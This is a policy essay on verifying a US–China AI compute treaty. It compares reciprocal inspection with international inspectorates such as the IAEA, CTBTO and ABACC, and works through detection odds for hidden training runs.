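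States with weak intelligence services gain the most from a central inspectorate, and many of them could not afford inspections of their own anyway. An agency can buy satellite images and study trade records for all of them. Powerful members can still influence where an agency looks, because it may rely on their intelligence, as the IAEA's investigations sometimes have. But once inspectors have visited a site, the weaker states learn about it directly from them.

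Finally, a permanent staff can monitor sites continuously and apply what it learns at one site to the next. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Reciprocal inspection can also be continuous, as the Americans showed at Votkinsk, but a government has less reason to build a worldwide network of sensors for a treaty that the next government may leave. The IAEA can spread its investment in monitoring over many sites. For example, it has authorised software that reviews camera footage at seven Canadian facilities and validated it for one in Japan.

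### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their draft treaty would therefore halt progress towards superintelligent AI, perhaps for decades. This aim is much more ambitious than a cap on training, and few governments share it. The draft's mechanisms are still worth studying because a more modest treaty would need many of them.

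The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Because many models above the limit already exist and anyone can download some of them, a separate rule bans using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

To make these limits enforceable, the draft requires every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, have fast connections between them or work on a task together, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a data centre into small pieces. Governments would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, and would update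 the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require permission and two weeks' notice, and broken chips would count as working ones until someone had certified their destruction.

The number 16 comes from the training thresholds. At a low numerical precision, an H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer achieves half of that, 16 of them manage about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, and

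10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or a little over a week.

Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule in days, but breaking the ban would take about two years.

That margin would shrink as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a model that had needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 3.7 × 10²², and the same 16 chips could train it in a month. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, which is probably its most contentious part and the hardest to verify. The shrinking margin is also an argument for a standing body that can lower the limits without a new treaty.

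The draft has such a body, the Coalition Technical Body. Its divisions would track chips, verify how their owners use them and test new models. Its Director-General could change the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. They would fund the technical body and appoint its Director-General, and they could veto its decisions.

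The technical body is only partly an inspectorate. It sets standards, receives declarations and coordinates the work, while the parties do much of the inspecting. A training run in the monitored range needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. The technical body must also pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing so that each can reach its own conclusions. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a way to reassure both powers while limiting their autonomy as little as possible. For those two powers, it looks a lot like reciprocal verification coordinated by a shared body. A Brazilian laboratory, however, would need permission from both, and Brazil would have no vote on the Council.

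The challenge inspections have a more serious flaw. They require consensus in the Council, so the United States could block an inspection in Texas, and China could block one in Guizhou. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its most important feature, that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. A state that used its veto would look guilty, and the draft allows other parties to respond to credible evidence of a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. But the next step after a blocked inspection may be an airstrike, and the draft omits some useful steps in between.

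A companion draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, proposes a stronger agency. Under Article III, an International Superintelligence Agency answers to a yearly conference in which every party has one vote. The agency's council decides by majority and has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the Security Council. Under Article X, the agency's own officials carry out challenge inspections. No state can veto an inspection of itself, although it has a say in who is on the team. Both versions require access within 24 hours, compared with the 108 hours allowed for chemical weapons inspections, and both limit challenges to 20 a year in each country.

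The companion draft is better designed to find violations but harder to get signed, given how firmly the White House has rejected global control of AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the two-member council and unanimous decisions. Both drafts also allow lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Armed forces may not accept the treaty otherwise, but lighter checks would mean less scrutiny in some of the places where a government would be most tempted to cheat.

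### The organisation proposed at Uppsala

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would combine the OPCW's institutional form, particularly the way it involves industry, with a monitoring network like that of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization. That network is planned to have 337 facilities worldwide, most of them stations that monitor for explosions or sample the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

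The AI equivalent would be a Global AI Monitoring Network. It would collect data on electricity grids, semiconductor exports and patterns of cloud use, along with technical readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would go where the data looked odd or where a member asked them to, and would make routine visits to the largest facilities. Suppose an operator declares 20,000 chips, but the site draws enough power for 50,000. The extra load might come from an aluminium smelter next door or an undeclared cluster, and a short visit would probably show which.

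The most original element is the automatic challenge, in which a large enough anomaly in the data would trigger an inspection. Under existing treaties, a government has to make a formal accusation, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this tends not to happen when the suspect has a powerful patron. Their proposal would remove the need for an accusation, which would particularly help small states because they have the most to lose from accusing a large one.

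It would also depend heavily on how often the network raised false alarms. If the network watched 2,000 data centres, assessed each one weekly, and raised a false alarm in one assessment out of 200, it would produce 520 false alarms a year, more than twice the number of industry visits the OPCW used to make annually. Analysts could clear most of them by phoning the operator, but someone would have to decide which alarms to drop, and a powerful state could lobby that person. A higher trigger would produce fewer alarms but miss more violations. Much of the design depends on how the triggers are calibrated, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues list among the work still to do.

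The network's sources are another weakness. Grid data would often come from the government under suspicion or from a utility it controls, and a company with something to hide would not volunteer its readings. A data centre with its own gas turbines might hardly appear in the grid data at all. Seismic stations avoid this problem because an explosion in one country shakes the ground in others. An AI network would be good at detecting mistakes and careless cheating, but it would still need satellites and informants to find a facility that a capable state was trying to hide.

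### Staff and speed

Both proposals assume that an agency can hire people who understand frontier AI. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for these figures, but the lowest engineering salary in their range is almost four times the highest inspector salary. Nuclear and chemical inspectors come from fields with fewer well-paid private jobs. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits staff to seven years' service, and a new agency would do better without that rule.

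The salaries would be affordable. A hundred specialists at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than the early cost estimates for the American agency that carried out INF inspections in the 1980s. Member governments might find it harder to accept inspectors earning several times as much as their own ministers. An agency could borrow staff from AI companies instead, but those staff would be inspecting their past and future employers or those employers' competitors. Staff on loan from governments would bring back the national loyalties that an agency is supposed to avoid.

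The objection is weaker than it looks, though. Much of the work does not need a machine-learning engineer. A technician can count chips and check seals, and a power analyst can read a meter, so the highly paid specialists can be reserved for questions such as whether a piece of code is what its owner claims. Reciprocal inspection has the same hiring problem, because civil service salaries in Washington and Beijing can't match what AI companies pay either. Two national inspectorates would also need two sets of specialists, while a central agency could use one set for both countries.

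The more serious objection is that a central inspectorate might be too slow to update its rules. The inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention have changed little since 1997 because chemical weapons have changed little, but AI rules might need revision every 6 to 24 months. International agencies have seldom worked at that pace. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, the convention's lists did not include that family of chemicals until June 2020, even though few governments doubted that they belonged there. The IAEA began a project in 2019 to make its methods for evaluating states more consistent and finalised the resulting procedure in 2024. By comparison, the two parties to the INF Treaty amended their inspection rulebook more than once a year on average.

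Some of this delay comes from consulting many governments, and a treaty can reduce it by letting the agency's staff make technical decisions. MIRI's 30-day emergency power is one way to do this. But it gives an official a lot of authority, and states that have just lost the right to train large models may not want that official to be able to lower the limit again at short notice.

An agency can start work before its treaty takes effect. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, in part because the United States and China have not ratified it. But a preparatory commission has been building and running the treaty's monitoring stations since the late 1990s, and it sends the data to its member states. It can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

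## Two further views: joint technical bodies, or no inspections yet

States can also set up a joint body, which they run together to collect or check data, and keep the final judgement for themselves. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint body since 1992, and the treaty banning nuclear tests gives a different part of the work to another such body. Some analysts reject all of these arrangements for AI because they think it is too early for treaty inspections or that AI is the wrong kind of thing to inspect.

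### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1980s Brazil and Argentina were both learning to enrich uranium, and neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their governments began to build trust by letting each other's experts visit the enrichment plants. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian official who helped write the inspection rules, described what came next in a mid-1990s talk, printed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. For much of 1990 the plan was reciprocal verification, with each country's nuclear commission inspecting the other's plants. The two sides exchanged lists of plants and material in January 1991 and started trial inspections before they had a treaty. The treaty they signed that July instead gave the work to a new organisation, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

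The inspectors still come from the two countries, and each inspects only the other country's plants. ABACC had about 70 inspectors when Marzo spoke, half from each country. They had jobs at home, some in enrichment plants or power stations, and worked for ABACC one inspection at a time. A team usually paired a safeguards specialist, who checked the books and measurements, with someone who worked at a similar plant and would notice a change in the design.

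A Commission with two members from each country oversees a small secretariat in Rio de Janeiro. The secretariat picks inspectors from a list the Commission has approved, equips them and evaluates their reports. It still has some independence. In 1995 it began unannounced inspections of a Brazilian enrichment plant on a navy base. The Argentine planning officer arranged each visit and kept the date from Marzo, his Brazilian counterpart. The operator could delay the inspectors for at most two hours after they arrived.

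An operator once refused to give inspectors information they had asked for, and they reported that they could reach no conclusion about the plant. The secretariat faxed all four members of the Commission. One of them told the country's foreign minister, who told the president, and a week later ABACC had the information. Marzo thought the IAEA would have been much slower, since its board might not meet for three months. But the quick result depended on a president who wanted the inspections to succeed. Neither country can outvote the other on the Commission, and Marzo admitted he didn't know what would happen if relations between them went bad.

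ABACC had carried out more than 3,200 inspections by 2021, according to *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021). It was then responsible for 50 sites in Argentina and 25 in Brazil, so the arrangement has worked with twice as many sites in one country as in the other.

The two governments also wanted the rest of the world to believe the results. In December 1991 they signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, under which the IAEA inspects the same plants. The two agencies must avoid duplicating each other's work, but each must reach its own conclusions. In the early years this sometimes put five or six inspectors in a tiny laboratory with a few kilograms of uranium. Marzo said the IAEA's inspectors brought their own instruments from Vienna to stay independent, and borrowed ABACC's when theirs broke. The agencies have since agreed on about forty procedures for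 sharing equipment. The arrangement is still in use, and ABACC (2026) hosted a meeting of the four parties' liaison committee on 3 November.

Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, has treated the four-party agreement as politically equivalent to an Additional Protocol, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. It is hard to know how much of that acceptance ABACC would have won without the IAEA.

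An American-Chinese version would lack the small community of specialists that Marzo relied on. Argentina and Brazil had so few nuclear specialists that they knew each other, and almost all of them worked with ABACC as advisers or inspectors, so a secret project would have been hard to staff. The United States and China have far too many AI engineers for the same to be true.

### Shared sensors, separate judgements

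Unlike ABACC's staff, the staff of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) do not judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. Countries that host its monitoring stations own and run them under the organisation's authority. The stations send their readings to a data centre, where analysts work out what happened and where, and filter out events that look like earthquakes or mining blasts. Every member can have all the data, raw and processed. The treaty, in the text published by the CTBTO (2023), leaves the final judgement on any event to the states.

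Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, contrast this with nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention, where states can ask the agency's staff to help judge a breach. The IAEA must also keep what it learns in a country confidential, whereas the CTBTO exists largely to share its data. A state with few seismologists can ask the data centre to study a particular event. The analysis counts as that state's own product, though all members can read it. This gives small states expert help without having the staff judge whether there was a breach.

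A dispute in early 2026 tested the arrangement. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that a senior American official accused China in February of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and that China called the charge groundless. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, confirmed that its sensors had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, and Floyd said the data alone could not show what had caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could not confirm or refute the accusation either. Everyone had much the same readings, but the two governments still disagreed about what they meant.

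An on-site inspection might settle such a dispute, but none can take place until nine more countries ratify the treaty. If it were in force, any member could request an inspection, citing the network's data, its own intelligence or both. The accused state would have 72 hours to explain itself. Within 96 hours of the request, the 51 states on the Executive Council would vote, and at least 30 would have to approve the inspection.

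This makes blocking an inspection quite easy. The accuser and the accused can't vote, so if both had seats on the Council, 20 of the other 49 members could stop the inspection by abstaining. A powerful country could probably find 20 governments that would rather not take sides. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, abstentions help a challenge inspection go ahead.

Once an inspection was approved, up to 40 inspectors, none of them from either country, could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days. The accusing state could send an observer if the accused state agreed. The Council would then consider whether anyone had broken the treaty, so member states would control both the decision to inspect and the conclusion.

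### A secretariat for large training runs

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, examines how a joint body might serve an AI agreement. In Daley's reference case, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations. Such a run is legal only if its owner declares it and accepts monitoring. The agreement gives each side warning of what the other is building but does not limit the models' capabilities.

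National law in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. The two countries would jointly govern a technical secretariat, which would receive narrowly specified records or reports, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access if the evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what would follow.

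Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a company's records show 10,000 H100s training a model for 60 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the training used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the company didn't have to declare it. But the inventory lists 60,000 chips at the site, and the site's power use suggests they were all busy. Together they could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The other 50,000 may have been running models for customers or training an undeclared model, so the secretariat would have good reason to ask for a visit.

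Whether this body is a small inspectorate or an aid to reciprocal verification depends largely on what happens when the host government refuses a visit. If the host can refuse, or if a tied vote between the two governments means no visit, the secretariat is a shared records office, and each government has to rely on its own intelligence and threats. If the visit goes ahead unless both governments call it off, the secretariat has a right of access and is an inspectorate, even if it employs only 30 people. Daley's secretariat can only request access, which puts it closer to a records office. But Daley also wants a rapid challenge process, and if that process ended in a right of entry, the secretariat would be an inspectorate.

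It also matters who judges the evidence. A secretariat could pass all its records to Washington and Beijing and let each draw its own conclusions, as the CTBTO does. Daley, however, wants the records kept narrow, because fuller ones could help a rival to spy. If the secretariat protects secrets by withholding some of what it sees and reporting only whether a run was below the threshold, the governments have to trust its analysis. It would then have much of an inspectorate's influence, with or without a right to enter buildings, even if neither government meant to create an independent judge.

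ABACC shows that the power to inspect can be separated from the power to declare a breach. Its secretariat can send inspectors to a sensitive plant without warning, but only the Commission, where the two countries have equal numbers of members, can formally tell them that one is in breach. This arrangement may be the most an American or Chinese government would accept, and it would at least give inspectors access before any dispute about a breach began.

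In the reference case, Daley assumes that both countries value warning and that neither expects a small lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly. A country that expected such a monopoly would have little reason to announce its largest training runs. Daley also treats the two-country agreement as a simplification, because other states host chips and cloud services that either side could use.

Chennery and colleagues would start with a smaller step before any international inspectorate, in which government inspectors inspect an AI laboratory. They treat this as bilateral because the two parties are the government and the laboratory. It does not require American officials to enter a Chinese data centre, or vice versa. The case for adding an inspectorate later rests partly on the record of challenge inspections, since institutional bodies conduct nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the team's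 data.

Starting with inspections of their own laboratories would let governments train inspectors and learn which records are useful, and a joint secretariat could later ask for the same records. But neither Washington nor Beijing has reason to believe the other's inspectors when they report on their own country's laboratories. Until someone checks the national inspectors, this first stage is domestic regulation and does not verify to either country that the other is complying. The evidence for starting this way is also indirect, because the mechanisms in the data come from arms control agreements between states.

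### The case against treaty inspections

The sceptics doubt that any of these bodies should exist yet. Afina and Lewis (2023) made an early version of this argument in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by Chatham House, a London think tank. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to obtain and leave traces that inspectors can find. AI is mostly software with many uses, and open models are very hard to contain, so they concluded that IAEA-style safeguards would not work. They preferred staged approval of AI products, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs, and an international body to gather evidence, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

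They were right about finished models, but they also acknowledged that training can need supercomputers, which most treaty proposals target. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chip registries to the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material, controls on chip supply to restrictions on enrichment, and power monitoring to environmental sampling. The last comparison is weaker, since a data centre's total electricity use doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. The paper also notes that a developer could split a training run among several providers, much as money launderers split payments to stay below reporting limits. Inspectors would have something to inspect, but the evidence would usually be weaker than in the nuclear case.

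Afina and Lewis also wrote, in June 2023, that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that controlling it too quickly could do harm. The risks have since become more concrete, at least in computer security. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. In June the US government restricted foreign access to it. A government can want warning of what a rival is training without believing that AI threatens human survival, and these events don't show that it does.

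A later essay, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), considers and rejects the chip argument. It describes the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, in which a group of countries controls materials that nobody else can get. The essay argues that chips are a poor substitute for uranium in such a cartel because smugglers already move them, China may learn to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the number anyone needs. It also points out that owning even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. It favors working through standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and existing regulators.

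This is a good argument against trying to keep AI from countries that don't have it, but it has less force against a treaty between countries that already do. The United States and the Soviet Union could both build as many medium-range missiles as they liked, and neither controlled the other's supply of anything important. Yet the INF Treaty worked, because each could count what the other had. Smuggling and domestic chip production would still make it harder to know whether a declared inventory is complete.

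The point about gradual value also supports the case for inspections. Inspectors have to find very small diversions of nuclear material if one bomb is enough to give a decisive advantage. But if the advantage from AI grows gradually, a little cheating brings only a small advantage, and an inspection system can miss it and still work. This would not hold if a slight lead could produce a sudden breakthrough, a possibility the essay mentions when discussing superintelligence.

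MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, object mainly to the timing. They want the American-Chinese dialogue to remain a regular exchange of technical advice, without bargaining or a binding treaty. Each country would share its ways of testing models and reducing risks, then act on its own judgement. They think red lines might come later, after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Their example is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which each side supported for its own reasons, whatever the other did. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they cite, instead wants the talks to aim for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's.

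For many risks, the Brookings approach is enough. A government that learns how to stop a model from helping terrorists will want to use the method even if its rival doesn't. But a country that limits training when its rival doesn't may fall behind. Neither country is likely to take that risk based only on the other's promise, and exchanging advice doesn't let them check whether the promise is kept.

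The two positions are closer than they look, because governments can test verification equipment without negotiating a treaty. Daley points out that the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test ban's monitoring system. Much of that work came before governments were ready to agree on a ban. AI would need a much faster schedule. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter amodo, reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

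Daley suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Each country might fit the same monitoring device to one of its own clusters, run a few known workloads, and tell the other what the device detected and what sensitive information it exposed. Neither would have to let in a foreign inspector, and MacCarthy and Schonander's technical dialogue would be a reasonable place to compare the results.

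## How much certainty counts as reasonable assurance

Two governments could use joint experiments to measure how often a monitoring device misses a hidden training run, but they would still have to decide how many misses to accept. That decision affects who could do the inspecting. Two states that check each other might well notice if one of them secretly doubled its computing power, yet have little chance of catching a single illegal training run before it ended. Reciprocal verification could therefore meet a modest standard but fail a strict one.

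### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American officials gave up on certainty long ago. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that verification experts avoided even the word "verifiability" because it implied something nobody could achieve. They spoke of "adequate" verification and graded their confidence in it on a five-step scale from high to very low. American law also treats verification as a matter of degree. The U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* section requires the Secretary of State to tell Congress how far an arms control agreement can be verified.

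Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, used the adequate standard to defend SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range weapons. He asked whether the United States would notice cheating large enough to pose a serious risk, and notice it in time to respond. The evidence did not have to be strong enough for a court. According to *SALT II*, a paper on the treaty in the CIA's released files, the government could act on evidence that merely made it uneasy, and the Soviet reply to its questions would also be evidence.

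The Reagan administration thought this was too lenient and asked for "effective" verification. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, attacked the assumption that small violations were irrelevant because they brought no real advantage. It argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant. Its main example was the SS-25, the missile that American inspectors at Votkinsk later had to tell apart from the SS-20.

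Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, gave the best-known definition of the new standard during the debate over the INF Treaty. It required the United States to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. This is very close to Brown's test. The two administrations disagreed mostly about which violations were significant and how likely detection had to be, and neither definition quantifies significance or likelihood.

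Negotiators can also make a standard easier to meet by changing what the treaty limits. A former Senate intelligence staff member, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2020), praised the INF Treaty and START because their main limits were well matched to what the United States could monitor. For AI, this reasoning favours limits on large chip clusters over limits on dangerous abilities.

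### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

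The gap between three and seven visits could have mattered little. If, to use invented numbers, 70 tremors a year had looked suspicious and inspectors had chosen among them at random, three visits would have given them a 4% chance of reaching a single secret test, and seven a 10% chance. Neither would satisfy a government that wanted near certainty. Inspectors who could pick out the most suspicious tremors would have done much better with either quota, so better seismology might have helped more than four extra visits.

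Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, found the same pattern more widely. In Daley's summary, instruments narrow the range of sensible standards, and politicians then choose within it. For example, a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but the method's usefulness depended on the geology, the construction and whatever else might reveal the project. Opponents of a test ban made assumptions that favoured the cheating country, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out and what would happen if the country was caught.

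Governments have even demanded inspections in the expectation that the other side would refuse. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of a 1985 book by Allan Krass, describes how President Nixon told his negotiators to insist on on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, thought Nixon must have known that the condition had little chance of being accepted. The Soviet side preferred to agree on a goal first and discuss checks afterwards. One of its ambassadors compared the American approach to quarrelling over how to store a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. (Krass supplies an American answer, which is that hunters should find out whether any way of preserving the skin exists before they shoot.)

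A government that disliked a limit on AI training could use Nixon's method today by pointing out that nobody can rule out a hidden cluster, then asking for a level of certainty that no inspector can supply. But the objection can also be sincere, and Krass believed that most arms control proposals raised some genuine concerns about verification. Negotiators could more easily tell sincere objections from insincere ones if they agreed on a standard of certainty, preferably a numerical one, before arguing about who should inspect.

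### Numbers from nuclear safeguards

The IAEA accepts in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible, and then defines how much missing material matters and how soon its inspectors need to notice. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency can't rule out a state making one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. "Conversion time" is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

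*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that inspectors visit more often where the material is closer to being usable in a weapon, typically every one, three or 12 months. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion. A month between visits is long compared with the ten days needed to convert the material, but that figure excludes transport and assembly of the bomb, and the agency adds visits at random times. Critics think the significant quantities are too high, perhaps by a factor of two to eight, and that modern enrichment plants have made the schedule out of date. The IAEA's standard is more precise than Nitze's, but it still depends on disputable choices.

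A compute treaty could copy this method. Suppose the significant quantity is a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A state that hid 7,900 H100s could finish such a run in a year, and one that hid 100,000 could finish it in 29 days. The number of chips that inspectors can't account for therefore determines the conversion time, which determines how often they need to inspect. These figures would soon be out of date. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then a year later 2,600 hidden H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time as the original 7,900.

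In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider a foolproof system that covers 80% of a state's computing hardware, and ask how worrying the other 20% would be. They answer that it depends on the political reasons for the agreement. It also depends on how much hardware the state has. By the arithmetic above, the uncovered 20% of a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, while the uncovered 20% of 20,000 would need two years. A treaty that guaranteed 80% coverage in every state would therefore give much less protection against the state with more hardware.

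### Levels of assurance in an audit

Auditors also offer limited assurance, which is weaker than reasonable assurance. The accountant asks questions, makes some checks and reports that nothing suggested the accounts were wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI companies.

At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and take most of what the company tells them on trust. At the second, they spend months with access to staff, internal documents and records of computing use, and can find sloppy work or a gap between policy and practice. A company that deliberately hid a training run could still fool them. At the third, they have full access to models and records for years. This should expose most undisclosed large runs if the company keeps good records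 of its computing use, the monitoring equipment works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent.

The fourth level is for a well-funded opponent that will exploit any chance to cheat. Several independent teams would inspect buildings at short notice and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" and think that an agreement between the United States and China may eventually need it. In January 2026 they judged it infeasible, but thought that if large investments began soon, the third level might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027. They also estimate, very loosely, that either level would cost several million dollars a year, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

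A treaty aimed only at violations large enough to shift the balance between two countries could work with less than the fourth level. Auditors at that level are supposed to catch even fairly small hidden runs, which is more than Nitze asked for. If every AI treaty needed the fourth level, it would hardly matter yet whether rivals or an agency did the inspecting, because neither could provide it.

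Reciprocal inspection even has an advantage at the third level. A government that sends its own people has good reason to believe that at least one auditor is honest, whereas it has to take an agency's staff more on trust. It has no such reason to believe that the monitoring equipment works, since the equipment sits in the rival's building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that treaty equipment should at least reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because tamper-proof equipment is too much to ask. This standard is sensible if inspectors check the seals often, since a state that breaks one can cheat undetected until the next check.

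### A hundred data centres

A worked example shows how far a modest scheme can go. Suppose a state declares 100 data centres, and each year a rival inspects 18 of them, New START's yearly quota, chosen at random. If one site is cheating, the chance that inspectors visit it in a given year is 18%. If five are cheating, the chance that they visit at least one is

1 − C(95,18) ÷ C(100,18) ≈ 64%.

Here C(100,18) is the number of ways to choose 18 sites out of 100, and C(95,18) is the number of those choices that miss all five cheating sites. If the cheating continues and the inspectors draw a fresh sample each year, their chance of visiting a single cheating site at least once in three years is 1 − 0.82³, or about 45%. With five cheating sites, their chance of visiting at least one in that time is about 95%.

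Inspectors can also visit a cheating site and miss the breach, because a rack of chips looks the same whether the work on it is legal or not. The third and fourth rows of the table therefore assume that each visit to a cheating site has only a 50% chance of exposing the breach. In the last row, the cheating happens at a site the state never declared, so that site is not among the 100 and inspectors never go there.

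| What the state is hiding | Chance of detection in one year | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|
| One cheating site, every visit exposes it | 18% | 45% |
| Five cheating sites, every visit exposes them | 64% | 95% |
| One cheating site, half of visits expose it | 9% | 25% |
| Five cheating sites, half of visits expose them | 38% | 76% |
| One undeclared site | 0% | 0% |

A government that mainly fears a large programme, spread over several declared sites and lasting for years, might reasonably accept these odds, since those in the second row reach the IAEA's target range by the third year. A government that fears one secret project should not. Inspectors would need 37 visits in a year for a 90% chance of visiting at least one of five cheating sites, and 90 visits if only one site were cheating. Lower odds may still deter a government that has a lot to lose from exposure, but nobody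 knows by how much. The IAEA calls the deterrent effect of its inspections essentially impossible to quantify.

The formula is the same whether the inspectors work for the United States, China or an international agency, but their inspection quota, choice of sites, skill and access to undeclared sites can differ.

An agency may get a larger quota of visits, because a government can admit its staff without admitting a rival's officers, but two governments could also agree on 37 visits. Inspectors' skill matters as much as the quota. If a single site is cheating, 18 visits by inspectors who always recognise a breach are as likely to catch it as 36 visits by inspectors who recognise it half the time. Agency staff who have seen data centres in many countries may be better at recognising breaches, although a national team would get to know its one rival's equipment very well.

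National inspectors probably do better at choosing sites, since they can act on their own government's intelligence without sharing it. Suppose a tip points to 30 of the 100 sites and the inspectors spend all 18 visits there. If the tip is right, their chance of visiting the one cheating site rises from 18% to 60%. If the tip is equally likely to be right or wrong, the chance is still 30%. But a state might learn where its rival gets its tips and cheat at the other 70 sites. A sensible team would therefore keep some visits random, so that the state can't know of any site inspectors will skip. Baker gives this kind of reason for random sampling.

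Undeclared sites are the scheme's worst weakness, and more visits to declared sites won't fix it. The INF Treaty and the IAEA's original safeguards had the same gap, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons in secret facilities while under those safeguards. The Additional Protocol has since given IAEA inspectors wider access, but Baker concludes that they still depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to go. So a central inspectorate usually has a stronger right to enter a suspicious building, but it isn't much better at finding one.

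Two rivals could write the same right of entry into their own treaty. With that right and good satellites, they might find hidden sites about as well as an agency would. Many other countries lack this option and, as the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes, must rely on the organisations that carry out their treaties.

### In time for what?

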